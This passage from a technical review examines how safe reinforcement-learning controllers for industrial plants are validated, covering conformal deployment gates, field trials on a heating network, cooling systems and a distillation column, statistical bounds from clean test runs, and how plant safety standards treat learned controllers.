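| The network stays fixed during calibration and testing | Updating it with calibration results |
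| The acceptable failure share is below 50% | No realistic safety requirement would |

The first assumption will often fail in practice. An engineer who trains 20 policies normally installs the one that looks best, and Jang and colleagues list this kind of selection as a violation. They also describe their grid of settings and seeds as a practical approximation to the policies the proof requires. The contract must also describe the plant's real operating conditions.

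### What the 10% covers

The guarantee limits the probability that a policy is both unsafe and deployed. Jang and colleagues report a different number, the false-go rate, which is the share of deployed policies that are unsafe. Suppose the procedure assesses 1,000 policies and deploys 100 unsafe ones, the most the guarantee allows on average. The false-go rate is then 12.5% if it deploys 800 policies in total, and 50% if it deploys 200.

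Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, found a gap of this kind in data on potential HIV drugs. Only 3% of the molecules were active. Conformal predictions at the 90% level were correct for about 90% of all molecules, yet about 80% of the molecules predicted to be active were inactive. Their method limits the expected share of errors among the selected cases. With a batch of candidate policies, a plant could use it to limit the expected share of deployed policies that are unsafe. For a single policy, the method would add nothing, because the expected share equals the joint probability.

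The contract also requires slightly more than the proof establishes. The probability that the procedure deploys a policy that then fails under randomly drawn conditions must be at most 10%, but even a policy that counts as safe may fail under 5% of conditions. If the procedure deploys unsafe policies 10% of the time and safe ones the other 90%, this probability could reach $0.10+0.90\times0.05$, or 14.5%.

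### Results on papermaking and Tennessee Eastman

Jang and colleagues compared DEPLOY-RL with other ways of screening policies, which they call gates, and with controllers that have no gate. "Coverage" in the table is the share of policies that receive a definite decision. The results are averages over the two simulators.

| Method | False-go rate | Coverage | False-go rate at 85% coverage | Search runs per policy |
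|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% | 4.8% | 152 |
| Deep Ensemble gate | 8.6% | 79.8% | 8.2% | 320 |
| Adaptive stress testing gate | 9.2% | 81.4% | 8.8% | 280 |
| Straddle gate | – | – | 7.2% | 185 |
| CPO without a gate | 12.8% | 89.4% | 11.8% | – |
| Robust MPC | 11.2% | 71.4% | 14.2% | – |
| PID | 22.3% | 94.1% | – | – |

DEPLOY-RL's false-go rate is about half that of the Deep Ensemble gate, the best alternative in the main comparison. The Straddle gate, which searches near the pass mark without favouring common conditions, appears only in the comparison at equal coverage. It comes closer to DEPLOY-RL, whose advantage there shrinks to a third. At 85% coverage, DEPLOY-RL's false-go rate rises even though it decides on fewer policies, and the Deep Ensemble gate's falls even though it decides on more. Both changes are smaller than the stated uncertainty of about one percentage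 point.

The false-go rate was lower on papermaking (3.7%) than on Tennessee Eastman (5.1%), where the disturbances vary more. Coverage includes rejections, so a gate that rejected every policy would have 100% coverage. The guarantee limits a joint probability, which can't be calculated exactly from the false-go rate without the number of policies deployed. But at most 88.6% of policies were deployed, so the joint probability was at most about 3.9%, well below the guaranteed limit of 10%.

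Removing the option to abstain had the largest effect, raising the false-go rate to 16.4%, compared with 12.0% without the targeted search and 8.2% without the weight on common conditions. But abstaining alone doesn't make the plant safe, because the fallback controller can fail too. Robust MPC had a false-go rate of 11.2% and PID 22.3%. The fallback in the experiments was a robust MPC with limits 15% tighter than the real ones, and it would be useful to know how often that controller fails.

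An engineer with one policy and a fast simulator could more simply run the policy under 500 fresh conditions from the contract and count the failures, as Jang and colleagues suggest doing for each calibration policy. At the speed of the revised Tennessee Eastman simulator, 500 runs of 48 hours would take about an hour and a half, against 27 minutes for the 152 runs of the search. Testing 500 calibration policies this way would take 250,000 runs, or about a month on the same computer. Testing the one policy directly would also measure that policy itself instead of relying on its resemblance to others. DEPLOY-RL saves enough time to be worthwhile when the simulator is slow or an engineer has many similar policies to decide on.

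### When the contract or the simulator is wrong

Jang and colleagues also tested what happens when the plant's operating conditions differ from the contract. With 10% of the assumed conditions wrong, the false-go rate rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. With 30% wrong, it reached 19.4%, so almost one in five deployed policies was unsafe. Repeatedly recalibrating on recent data lowered the rate to 9.2%. Applying the procedure to a different process without retraining gave a false-go rate of 12 to 15%.

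*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that the loss of reliability has an upper limit that depends on how much the new cases differ from the calibration cases. To use this limit, a plant operator would need to know how large the difference is, but when a disturbance is unfamiliar, the operator may find out only after the policy is running.

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that "guarantees are simulator-relative", so even a perfect contract would not close the gap between simulation and reality. They recommend checking the simulator against the plant, recalibrating regularly and first running the policy in shadow mode, in which it proposes actions while the existing controller operates the plant.

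The papermaking simulator was compared with held-out production data, including the typical spread of the measurements, how they changed over time and how the line responded to sudden changes. The Tennessee Eastman model cannot be checked this way, because Eastman altered the process before publishing it and no physical plant matches the model exactly.

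## Learned controllers on real equipment: a factory heating network, cooling systems and a distillation column

The simulator of a heating network in Darmstadt has a physical counterpart, unlike the Tennessee Eastman model, so researchers at the city's Technical University could test the same policy in simulation and on the plant. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) compares a policy with the network's existing rule-based controller on five measures. The policy did better than the controller on four measures in simulation, but worse on four on the plant.

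Commercial deployments on cooling systems and a distillation column have better reported results. They also relied more on people and conventional controls.

### The heating network in Darmstadt

The network is part of the ETA Research Factory, a test site that resembles an ordinary industrial energy system. The network heats the production machines and the building. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to make heat and electricity, and a boiler makes only heat. An active storage tank takes in surplus heat and releases it later, so the factory can generate electricity when prices are high and use the heat afterwards. A second tank, the buffer, sits between the heat producers and the consumers, and no controller can operate it directly.

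The water at the top of the buffer should be at least 70 °C during production and 55 °C when the factory only heats the building. Below these targets, consumers get cooler water than they need. The safety limits apply to the middle of the buffer, which must stay between 45 and 85 °C during production and between 40 and 85 °C otherwise. The water at the top can therefore be well below its target without breaking a safety limit.

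Every three minutes, the policy chooses one of three settings for each of four devices, which gives 81 combinations. The boiler and the two power units can be off or run at either of two temperature setpoints, and the active storage can charge, discharge or idle. Unlike action repair, an action mask removes forbidden choices before the policy picks one. Here, the mask keeps each power unit running for at least three hours after it starts, because frequent starts wear the unit out.

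The mask protects the power units but does nothing to keep the buffer within its limits. It could make overheating more likely, because a unit that started an hour ago has to keep producing heat for two more hours.

The temperature requirements are part of the reward, as in SMPL and SustainGym. The reward subtracts the costs of electricity, gas and maintenance, as well as penalties for temperature deviations, starting a unit, running it too briefly, and ending an episode early. Lademann and colleagues weighted these penalties relative to the monetary terms, using the rule-based controller as a reference. They trained the policy with PPO in a simulator, using seven-day episodes.

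On the plant, an industrial computer runs the rule-based controller by default, and the policy's commands overwrite that controller's choices. Simpler control loops continue to run the pumps and valves. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer leaves its permitted range, the rule-based controller takes over until the temperature is back in range, and then the policy resumes automatically.

### A lead in simulation that disappeared on the plant

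The simulated test lasted 90 days and the test on the plant three days.

| Measure | Rules, simulated | RL, simulated | Rules, plant | RL, plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean runtime of the power units (hours; longer means less wear) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
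| CO₂ emissions (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

The rise in the policy's operating cost from 7.2 to 8.6 cents is not a clean measure of the simulation-to-reality gap, because the two tests also covered different periods. The rules ran in both tests, so they can serve as a reference. With $R$ for the policy's result and $B$ for the rules' result, the change in their difference is

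$$G=(R_{\text{plant}}-B_{\text{plant}})-(R_{\text{sim}}-B_{\text{sim}}).$$

For operating cost, $G=(8.6-8.3)-(7.2-8.8)=1.9$ cents. For the temperature shortfall, $G=(3.5-1.1)-(0.9-1.1)=2.6$ K. These figures isolate the simulator's errors only if the change of period affected both controllers equally.

The policy lost its lead in energy efficiency because the rules' figure rose by five percentage points while its own barely changed. The simulator may have underestimated the rules' efficiency, or conditions during the three days on the plant may have favored them.

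Wear is an exception to this pattern. Lademann and colleagues write that the policy also did worse on wear at the plant, but their table shows its mean runtime rising from 4.4 to 10.8 hours, close to the mean under the rules. This improvement is based on at most six runs, because the policy never used the second power unit and only six runs averaging 10.8 hours fit into 72 hours.

In both tests, the policy kept the active storage in constant use and often switched it between charging and discharging. This steadied the temperatures but did not take advantage of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues attribute this mainly to the absence of forecasts in the policy's inputs, the weights in the reward and the discounting of later rewards. These factors explain why the policy did not use price changes, but not why its results changed, because all three were the same in the simulator.

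### What a fit within 6% ensures

Lademann and colleagues built the simulator from a software library for developing such controllers and calibrated it with measurements from the plant. In *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, an earlier paper on the same network, Lademann, Clement and colleagues reported that the simulator underestimated electricity use by 13.3% and gas use by 11.6% over 24 hours. After the later calibration, the errors over two days were 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. Several calibrated values ended at the edge of their allowed ranges, which suggests that the model or the measurements still had errors.

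A fit of this kind shows that the simulator gets total energy use about right for the two days. It is little evidence that the simulator gets the timing right, because errors at different times can cancel in the total. For example, a simulator that is 10 kilowatts too high all Monday and 10 kilowatts too low all Tuesday has no error in its two-day total.

It also does not check the temperatures, although the limits apply to them. Suppose a factory draws 50 kilowatts of heat from a tank holding 5 cubic metres of water, and the real heat supply is 5% lower than the simulated one. Unless the policy corrects for the shortfall, the real tank cools by about 0.43 K per hour relative to the simulation and is 3.4 K colder after eight hours.

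An error of 5 or 6% also does not mean that a simulated saving of 18% will be achieved on the real plant. The earlier validation used the conventional control strategy. A policy that constantly switches the storage may put the plant into conditions that the validation did not cover, where the simulator's error could be much larger. Training can make this worse by favouring actions that look good only because the simulator is wrong, a tendency that Zhang and colleagues saw in SMPL. The Darmstadt results do not show whether this happened.

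### What three days can show

In the tests on the plant, Lademann and colleagues controlled the heat demand, the electricity demand of other factory processes and the operating mode, but could not give both controllers the same starting temperatures. This difference matters in a three-day test. If a tank starts 30 K too cold and warms up evenly over six hours, the warm-up alone adds 1.25 K to the average shortfall over three days, compared with 0.04 K over 90 days.

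The difference of 0.3 cents in operating cost is therefore weak evidence that the policy costs more than the rules. The temperature shortfall is stronger evidence of a problem because the difference is larger, but an average of 3.5 K could mean that the water is always 3.5 K too cool or that it is 14 K too cool for a quarter of the time.

The shortfall is also a poor measure of safety because it excludes overheating and includes any time when the fallback controller was running. Lademann and colleagues do not report how often that controller took over, so their "operational stability" describes the policy and the fallback together.

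Simulating the same three days from the measured starting temperatures would give a cleaner comparison. Lademann, Clement and colleagues (2026), in *Supplementary Material*, have published data that could help, including demand, prices and production mode at one-minute resolution. The data accompany *Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, a paper accepted by *Advances in Applied Energy*. The paper compares RL on the same network with MPC and with a market-based controller, in which software agents bid in a local auction.

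### Cooling systems without a simulator

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments by a team from DeepMind, Google and the cooling equipment maker Trane. They controlled the machinery that supplies chilled water to a university campus and to a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. A rule-based controller from Trane normally ran both systems. The team avoided the simulation-to-reality gap by training on data from the real equipment.

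Ten neural networks predicted the effects of proposed settings, such as water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps running. One output was the energy used over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 were the highest or lowest values that quantities subject to limits would reach in that time. The team retrained the networks every day.

Every five minutes, the system generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that respected a list of fixed rules. It then discarded every candidate that failed

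$$\mu+\alpha\sigma\le u,$$

where $\mu$ is the networks' average prediction for a limited quantity, $\sigma$ the spread of their predictions, and $u$ the limit. Luo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1. Suppose the water must stay at or below 7 °C and the average prediction is 6.8. If the spread is 0.1, the candidate passes at 6.9. If the spread is 0.4, it fails at 7.2. From the remaining candidates, the system usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar allowance for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions it tried a promising but less certain one, to gather new data.

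The spread works like the back-offs of Pan and colleagues, with a wider margin where the networks disagree. But networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. Early versions often predicted from the sensor readings alone, without using the proposed action. Their prediction error on the old records was still low, because Trane's rules had produced the same actions so consistently that the records hardly showed what other actions would do.

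Luo and colleagues found the problem by testing the networks against a few dozen relationships that engineers already knew, such as that running too many chillers at low demand uses extra energy. They made the combined score their main criterion for deploying a new version. They also stopped training on data recorded while the rules were in control, although they had about ten times as much of it as data recorded under the policy.

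### Who wrote the limits, and who could switch the policy off

Trane, the building managers and the DeepMind team wrote 59 constraints on actions and 24 on measured quantities. The system could guarantee the action constraints because it never sent an action that broke one. Meeting the constraints on measured quantities depended on predictions, and the team accepted occasional violations.

Luo and colleagues considered penalties in the reward, but found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who ran the buildings. Ray and colleagues had made the same objection to fixed penalties in Safety Gym. Hard limits were also difficult to write, because managers could recognise a bad situation but had never had to list all of them in advance. Some combinations of constraints left no permitted action, and some limits were so tight that Trane's own controller broke them. The team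 relaxed both kinds of constraint during the trials. A violation count from the early weeks therefore depends on the quality of the limits as well as the quality of the policy.

The team wrote rules to set the number of chillers running instead of leaving that decision to the policy. Chillers may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off safely requires knowing whether the others can provide enough cooling for that long, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

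The building's control system checked each action and could change it before it reached the equipment. Control returned to Trane's rules automatically if the policy broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Trane and DeepMind could also switch the policy off by hand. A person at Trane then had to switch it back on, unlike in the Darmstadt system.

One of the policy's successes shows why such a check is useful. A sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor used to determine whether the water was within its limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C). The policy learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced water at exactly 45 °F. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water 2 °F above the limit until the networks had learned from new data. Luo and colleagues saw sensor readings jump after such a recalibration.

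### Three months of alternating days

For three months at each site, the policy and Trane's rules controlled the cooling on alternate days. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after every switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. This is a much stronger test than the one in Darmstadt, because both controllers ran under nearly the same conditions many times. The policy used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the commercial building. The team had tuned Trane's rules before the trials, so the saving over an average installation might be larger.

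At one site, the policy kept the 24 measured quantities within their limits most of the time, about as reliably as the rules did. The rules are a sensible standard because the building managers already accepted their record. But Luo and colleagues do not report how often the policy lost control of the plant. Because of the alternating days, the policy normally ran for only a day at a time, so a problem that builds up over a week would have been hard to see. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment has little spare capacity and the limits are presumably hardest to keep.

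*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting deployment. They built on a system that had run for longer in Google's data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), a company statement, reported that this earlier system cut energy use by around 30% on average, measured against past performance rather than on alternating days. Local controllers checked every action against their own limits, and the operators kept the system within a narrow range, giving up some savings for safety. The survey does not count the system as confirmed RL because it lacks a public primary source, though Luo and colleagues describe their own RL algorithm as similar.

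More recent results from data centres are mixed. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Zhan and colleagues in which offline RL saved 14 to 21% of energy in a working data centre. But *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that learned controllers have lost effectiveness in the field as conditions changed, and that simplified assumptions about demand make simulated results look too good.

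*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling modelled on the Frontier supercomputer, includes a plan for moving a policy from the simulator to a real data centre. The policy would first train in the simulator along with a safety layer, then control test hardware, then run in shadow mode in the data centre, and finally take over gradually.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The longest-running of these deployments, at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, has the least independent evidence. The plant belonged to JSR until April 2022, when the business became ENEOS Materials. It uses a distillation column to purify butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Attempts to automate this with PID and more advanced control had failed.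 Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, offered to try RL.

The following account of training and results comes from Yokogawa and its customer. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the policy in it. In Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, a Yokogawa vice president writes that the algorithm, which the company developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, needed only about 30 learning trials. The team then checked the policy against past records and live data, and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions.

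For the next six months, the policy only made recommendations. Operators typed the ones they accepted into the control system, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored. Unlike in shadow mode, the team could see how the column responded to the accepted recommendations, but not how it would have responded to the rejected ones.

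A 2021 collection of examples from FDMA, Japan's fire and disaster management agency, describes the project's safeguards at a stage when operators still made the final decision. It specifies that the policy's output must stay within the range the equipment can safely handle, and that interlocks and alarms work independently of the policy. FDMA's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* describes the examples as based on actual reliability assessments. JSR supplied the plant information and evaluated safety, and Yokogawa built the control system.

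These safeguards stayed in place when the policy took direct control of the valves, and operators could return to conventional control at any time. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

### From 35 days to four years

The first test of direct control ran for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, when the plant shut down for planned maintenance. The partners had set a minimum of 30 days. Yokogawa reports that all the product met its specifications and that people had to do little more than monitor the system.

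In an interview in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say that several operators telephoned during the test to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They evidently left it running. The absence of manual takeovers therefore reflects a decision to trust the policy as well as the policy's behaviour, and it would have been useful to count the calls as near-interventions.

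Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system after about a year of operation. It had kept working as outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C over the year, and had cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the 40% covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's steam use. Yokogawa made this comparison with operators' earlier work, rather than alternating control methods from day to day as Luo and colleagues did.

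Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether one policy ran all year. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and presented this as a sign of robustness. The later account says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown. If so, the year of operation mostly tested the revised version, and the original policy's record covers little more than the 35 days.

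Sakura told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the system had run for more than four years without problems related to the model. That is far longer than the other trials. The published accounts do not include records of the liquid level, alarms or interlock trips. The staff say the policy works within 5% of the target level and hope to reach 2%, but they do not say how often the level leaves the 5% band.

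Yokogawa has since applied the method to a larger process. In October 2025, it announced that several RL policies were jointly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). Engineers again trained the policies in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and kept the plant's existing safety functions. In initial results, the plant used 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less electricity. Detailed evaluation was still under way, and the announcement gives no figures on limit violations.

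### The policy and the layers around it

| | Heating network | Cooling systems | Distillation column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | In a simulator | On plant data, repeated daily | In a simulator, then refined with plant data |
| Limits learned or predicted by the policy | Penalties for temperature deviations | 24 predicted quantities | Not published in detail |
| Limits imposed on its actions | Minimum runtime | 59 constraints, checks by the building's system | Safe output range |
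| Fallback | Rules, automatic in both directions | Rules, with a manual return to the policy | Conventional control, started by an operator |
| Time in control | 3 days | 3 months per site, every other day | 35 days, then over 4 years |
| Evidence | Research paper | Paper by the companies involved | Mostly company statements |

The policy contributed most to safety in the cooling systems, where it predicted and avoided violations. Even there, the firm guarantees covered only its actions, and other software and people could take over. None of the published descriptions mentions training against a cost budget, so these trials provide no direct evidence of how Lagrangian methods or CPO, which dominate the benchmarks, would behave on a plant.

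The results also don't show how safe any of the policies would be without the fallback controller. Suppose one policy needs the fallback 40 times a month and another never does. If the fallback works every time, the plant's temperatures may look much the same under both policies, but the first would be far more dangerous if the fallback failed. None of the three projects has published its number of takeovers, which is the closest equivalent on a plant to a benchmark's cost.

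In Darmstadt, the fallback rules take over only after the buffer has left its permitted range. This may be acceptable in a hot-water tank, where temperatures change slowly, but not in a reactor where the reaction can run away. If the temperature rises by 2 K per minute and the fallback needs three minutes to stop the rise, it has to take over at least 6 K below the limit, and earlier if the rise is accelerating.

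Switching back to the policy also needs a margin. If the policy resumes as soon as the temperature is back in range, it may repeat the mistake, and the plant can alternate between the two controllers near the limit. Waiting until the temperature is well inside the range reduces the switching. Requiring a person to turn the policy back on, as Trane did, also gives someone a chance to find out why it failed.

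## What clean test runs can prove, and what plant safety standards ask

ENEOS Materials reports more than four years of operation without a problem caused by its policy. Many benchmark results rest on ten or fifty episodes. A simple calculation shows how much a clean record can prove. Suppose a policy breaks a limit in a share $p$ of runs and the runs are independent. The chance that all $n$ runs are clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound on the violation probability:

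$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If the true probability were higher than this, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Above about 30 clean runs, $3/n$ is close enough to the exact upper bound. Ten runs, the default in Stable-Baselines3 and the number in SafeOR-Gym, can all be clean even if the policy breaks a limit in one run out of four. If all 128 of CRAX's episodes were clean, the bound would be 2.3%. An engineer who wants a bound of 1% needs 299 runs if all are clean and 473 if one is not. If PC-Gym's penalised policy broke a limit in 1 of its 50 episodes, as its figures suggest, the upper bound is about 9%.

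### When 300 runs count as fewer

Running a deterministic simulator 300 times under identical conditions provides no more evidence than running it once, and the same is probably true of SafeOR-Gym's ten evaluation episodes on most problems. Even the 95% bound for a single run doesn't apply in these cases, because the scenario was not chosen at random from those a plant would face.

Runs can also be partly dependent. Suppose a researcher tests a grid policy 300 times, but on only 10 different months of demand data, with 30 runs each. Statisticians estimate the effective number of runs as

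$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per group and $\rho$ the correlation between runs in the same group. With $\rho=0.5$, the 300 runs are worth about 19, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 14%.

Picking the best of many policies also weakens the bound. Suppose an engineer tests 20 policies 50 times each, and every policy breaks a limit in 6% of runs. Each policy has a 4.5% chance of a clean record, but the chance that at least one has a clean record is 60%. If one does, the engineer would install it with a bound of 5.8%, which is below its true rate. The engineer can avoid this problem by calculating the bound from fresh runs of the chosen policy.

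The most serious restriction is that the bound covers only the conditions from which the runs came. ISO/IEC TR 5469, international guidance on AI in safety systems, lists as a key assumption of statistical evaluation that the test data are sufficiently similar to what the system meets in use. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces that guidance unchanged. Alhazmi's 39 runs on the Tennessee Eastman process would give a bound of 7.4% if their disturbances were a random sample of those a plant meets, but they came from a fixed list, so the runs don't establish that bound. DEPLOY-RL's guarantee has the same restriction.

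### From runs to years

Plant engineers express risk per year. If failures occur at a constant rate, a clean record of $T$ years gives an upper bound of about $3/T$ failures per year. Three hundred clean Tennessee Eastman runs of 48 hours total 1.6 years, which gives an upper bound of 1.8 shutdowns a year. Four clean years at ENEOS Materials would give a bound of 0.75 a year.

A company might tolerate one explosion in 10,000 years. Showing this by testing alone would take about 30,000 years without an explosion. A simulator running at the speed of the revised Tennessee Eastman model could cover that period in just under two years on one ordinary computer, or in about a week on a hundred. But the result would cover only failures that the simulator can produce. In real plants, valves corrode, technicians wire sensors the wrong way round and suppliers deliver the wrong chemical, and a simulator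 includes such events only if somebody programmed them.

### How a process plant makes its case

Process engineers avoid this problem by dividing the claim into parts they can check separately. They begin with a hazard analysis. A team examines each vessel and pipe in the plant, asks what would happen with too much flow, no flow or too high a temperature, and records the causes, consequences and existing protection.

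The team then counts the independent protection layers between each cause and the accident. In the cooled reactor from the beginning, an alarm might sound at 360 kelvin so that an operator can act. At 365 kelvin, a safety instrumented system (SIS) stops the feed. This automatic trip has its own sensor, logic and valve, separate from the equipment that normally controls the temperature. The last layer might be a relief valve. IEC 61511, the process industries' standard for safety instrumented systems, rates a trip by its probability of failing when needed. Each safety integrity level (SIL) covers a tenfold range of that probability.

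| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Clean demands needed to show the upper limit by testing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 29,956 |

The last column applies the formula above, with 95% confidence. Engineers usually calculate the probability of failure instead from the failure rates of the parts, the number of spares and the time between inspections. Suppose a trip valve fails once in 100 years on average and a technician tests it every year. A failure then goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the valve is out of action 0.5% of the time and would fail on 1 demand in 200. No similar calculation works for a neural network, because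 it has no parts with known failure rates.

The standard lets a plant claim that its ordinary control system, which it calls the basic process control system, reduces a risk by a factor of at most 10. To claim more, the plant has to design and manage the control system to the same standard as a safety system. Engineers also can't assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. *Process control systems*, guidance posted on an engineering forum, is stricter and treats failure of the control system only as part of how an accident begins. In its example, a control system doses reagents in a batch process. If a wrong quantity could start an unintended reaction, something other than that control system has to provide the protection.

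A learned policy belongs in this ordinary layer, whether it moves the valves or sends setpoints to PID loops. Its mistakes are possible causes of an accident. It can count as protection against another cause, such as a hot feed, but not against an excursion it started. The same rule applies to fallback controllers. One like the rule-based controller in Darmstadt would get little credit as protection if it read the same temperature sensor as the policy, because one faulty sensor would give both a wrong reading.

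### A policy that leans on the trip

The layers behind a controller work only when it lets them down, so their reliability has to match how often that happens. Layer of protection analysis, one of the methods in BSI's *BS IEC 61511-3* (2003), makes the connection by multiplication. Suppose the reactor's operators miss 1 alarm in 10, the trip fails 1 time in 200, and the company tolerates one runaway in 10,000 years. With no relief valve, the frequency of runaways is

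$$f_{\text{runaway}}=f_{\text{alarm}}\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{200}.$$

| How often the temperature reaches the alarm | Demands on the trip | Runaways | Failure probability the trip would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 20,000 years | 1 in 100 |
| Once in 2 years | 1 in 20 years | 1 in 4,000 years | 1 in 500 |
| 5 times a year | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 400 years | 1 in 5,000 |

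A PID loop that triggers the alarm once in ten years meets the target. If a learned policy saves energy by running hotter and triggers the alarm five times a year, runaways become 50 times as frequent, and the plant would need to replace its SIL 2 trip with a SIL 3 trip. Nobody would notice the increase from the accident record, because even at one runaway in 400 years, the chance of ten years without one is 97.5%.

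The calculation may also make the policy look safer than it is. Operators who hear an alarm often may take it less seriously, and if they miss one in five instead of one in ten, the risk doubles. Every successful trip also leads to a restart, which has its own dangers.

A budget of 25 over 1,000 steps allows operation above the limit 2.5% of the time, or about 13,000 minutes a year. If the limit is the alarm setting and each excursion lasts ten minutes, there would be roughly 1,300 alarms and 130 demands on the trip every year. At that frequency, the trip is effectively part of the temperature control. The multiplication above also no longer applies, and IEC 61511 rates a trip with more than one demand a year by its dangerous failures per hour.

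This also suggests a more useful way for a benchmark to measure safety violations. A simulator could count each separate excursion above the alarm setting, and each one that goes on to reach the trip setting, and convert both counts into events per year. An engineer could use those rates directly in the analysis, whereas a count of hot minutes would first have to be converted using the length of a typical excursion.

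### Hazards that the cost functions leave out

A hazard analysis starts from causes, while a benchmark's cost function usually counts consequences, such as a temperature above a limit. The comparison below uses five causes that would appear in almost any plant's hazard analysis.

| Cause | Typical question for the reactor | Coverage in the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor failure | What if the thermometer reads ten degrees low? | PC-Gym adds measurement noise and *safe-control-gym* disturbs measurements; neither is the same as a sensor stuck at a plausible value |
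| Stuck valve | What if the coolant valve stays half closed? | Tennessee Eastman has two sticking valves; SafeOR-Gym's equipment obeys every permitted command |
| Start-up | Can the reaction run away before the temperature settles? | Durkin and colleagues have a start-up task; most others begin in normal operation |
| Operator error | What if someone leaves a valve shut after maintenance? | None of the published cost definitions has a term for it |
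| Wrong model | What if the reaction is faster than expected? | Pan and colleagues vary the reaction parameters; SustainGym tests on later data |

Most of these gaps come from the choice of episodes, not the cost formula. A cost of 1 for each step above 360 kelvin would register overheating whether a stuck valve or a bad policy caused it, as long as some episodes included a stuck valve. Sensor failure is an exception, because if the simulator checks the limit against the reading instead of the true temperature, a thermometer that reads ten degrees low masks the violation in both the policy's input and the cost.

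Most of the formulas also omit severity. TR 5469 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A 0-or-1 cost, for example, is the same whether or not anyone was near the tank.

TR 5469 also describes how to derive test data from a hazard analysis. Each scenario the analysis identifies needs its own data. The data should cover the scenario's reasonable variations, be numerous and diverse enough, and give stable results when the inputs change slightly. For a stuck coolant valve, a researcher would vary the valve position, the time of the failure and the feed temperature.

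Tests organised in this way prove much more per run. Suppose maintenance records show that the coolant valve sticks once in 20 years, and the policy keeps the reactor below its trip setting in 300 independent runs with a stuck valve. The policy would then fail to do so in at most about 1% of such events, so this cause would lead to a demand on the trip at most about once in 2,000 years. Three hundred runs of normal operation would support a much weaker bound, because the valve would hardly ever stick in them. The argument still depends on the maintenance records and on a simulator that models the physics of a stuck valve correctly.

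Some faults are too severe for any controller to handle. If the coolant valve sticks fully closed, even a perfect policy may reach the trip setting, so a benchmark should compare the learned policy with an oracle before counting the run against the learned policy.

### What the guidance recommends

Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* explains that TR 5469 is a technical report, which gives guidance but sets no binding requirements. According to the report, mature safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. It classifies AI by how a plant uses it and how well engineers can verify it.

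Usage Level A1 covers AI that makes decisions inside a safety function, such as a neural network that decides when to trip the reactor. Level B covers AI that engineers use only while developing a safety system. At Level C, the AI has no safety function but can affect one indirectly. The report's example is a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, as the policy in the worked example does. At Level D, the AI is separated from the safety function well enough to have no effect on it.
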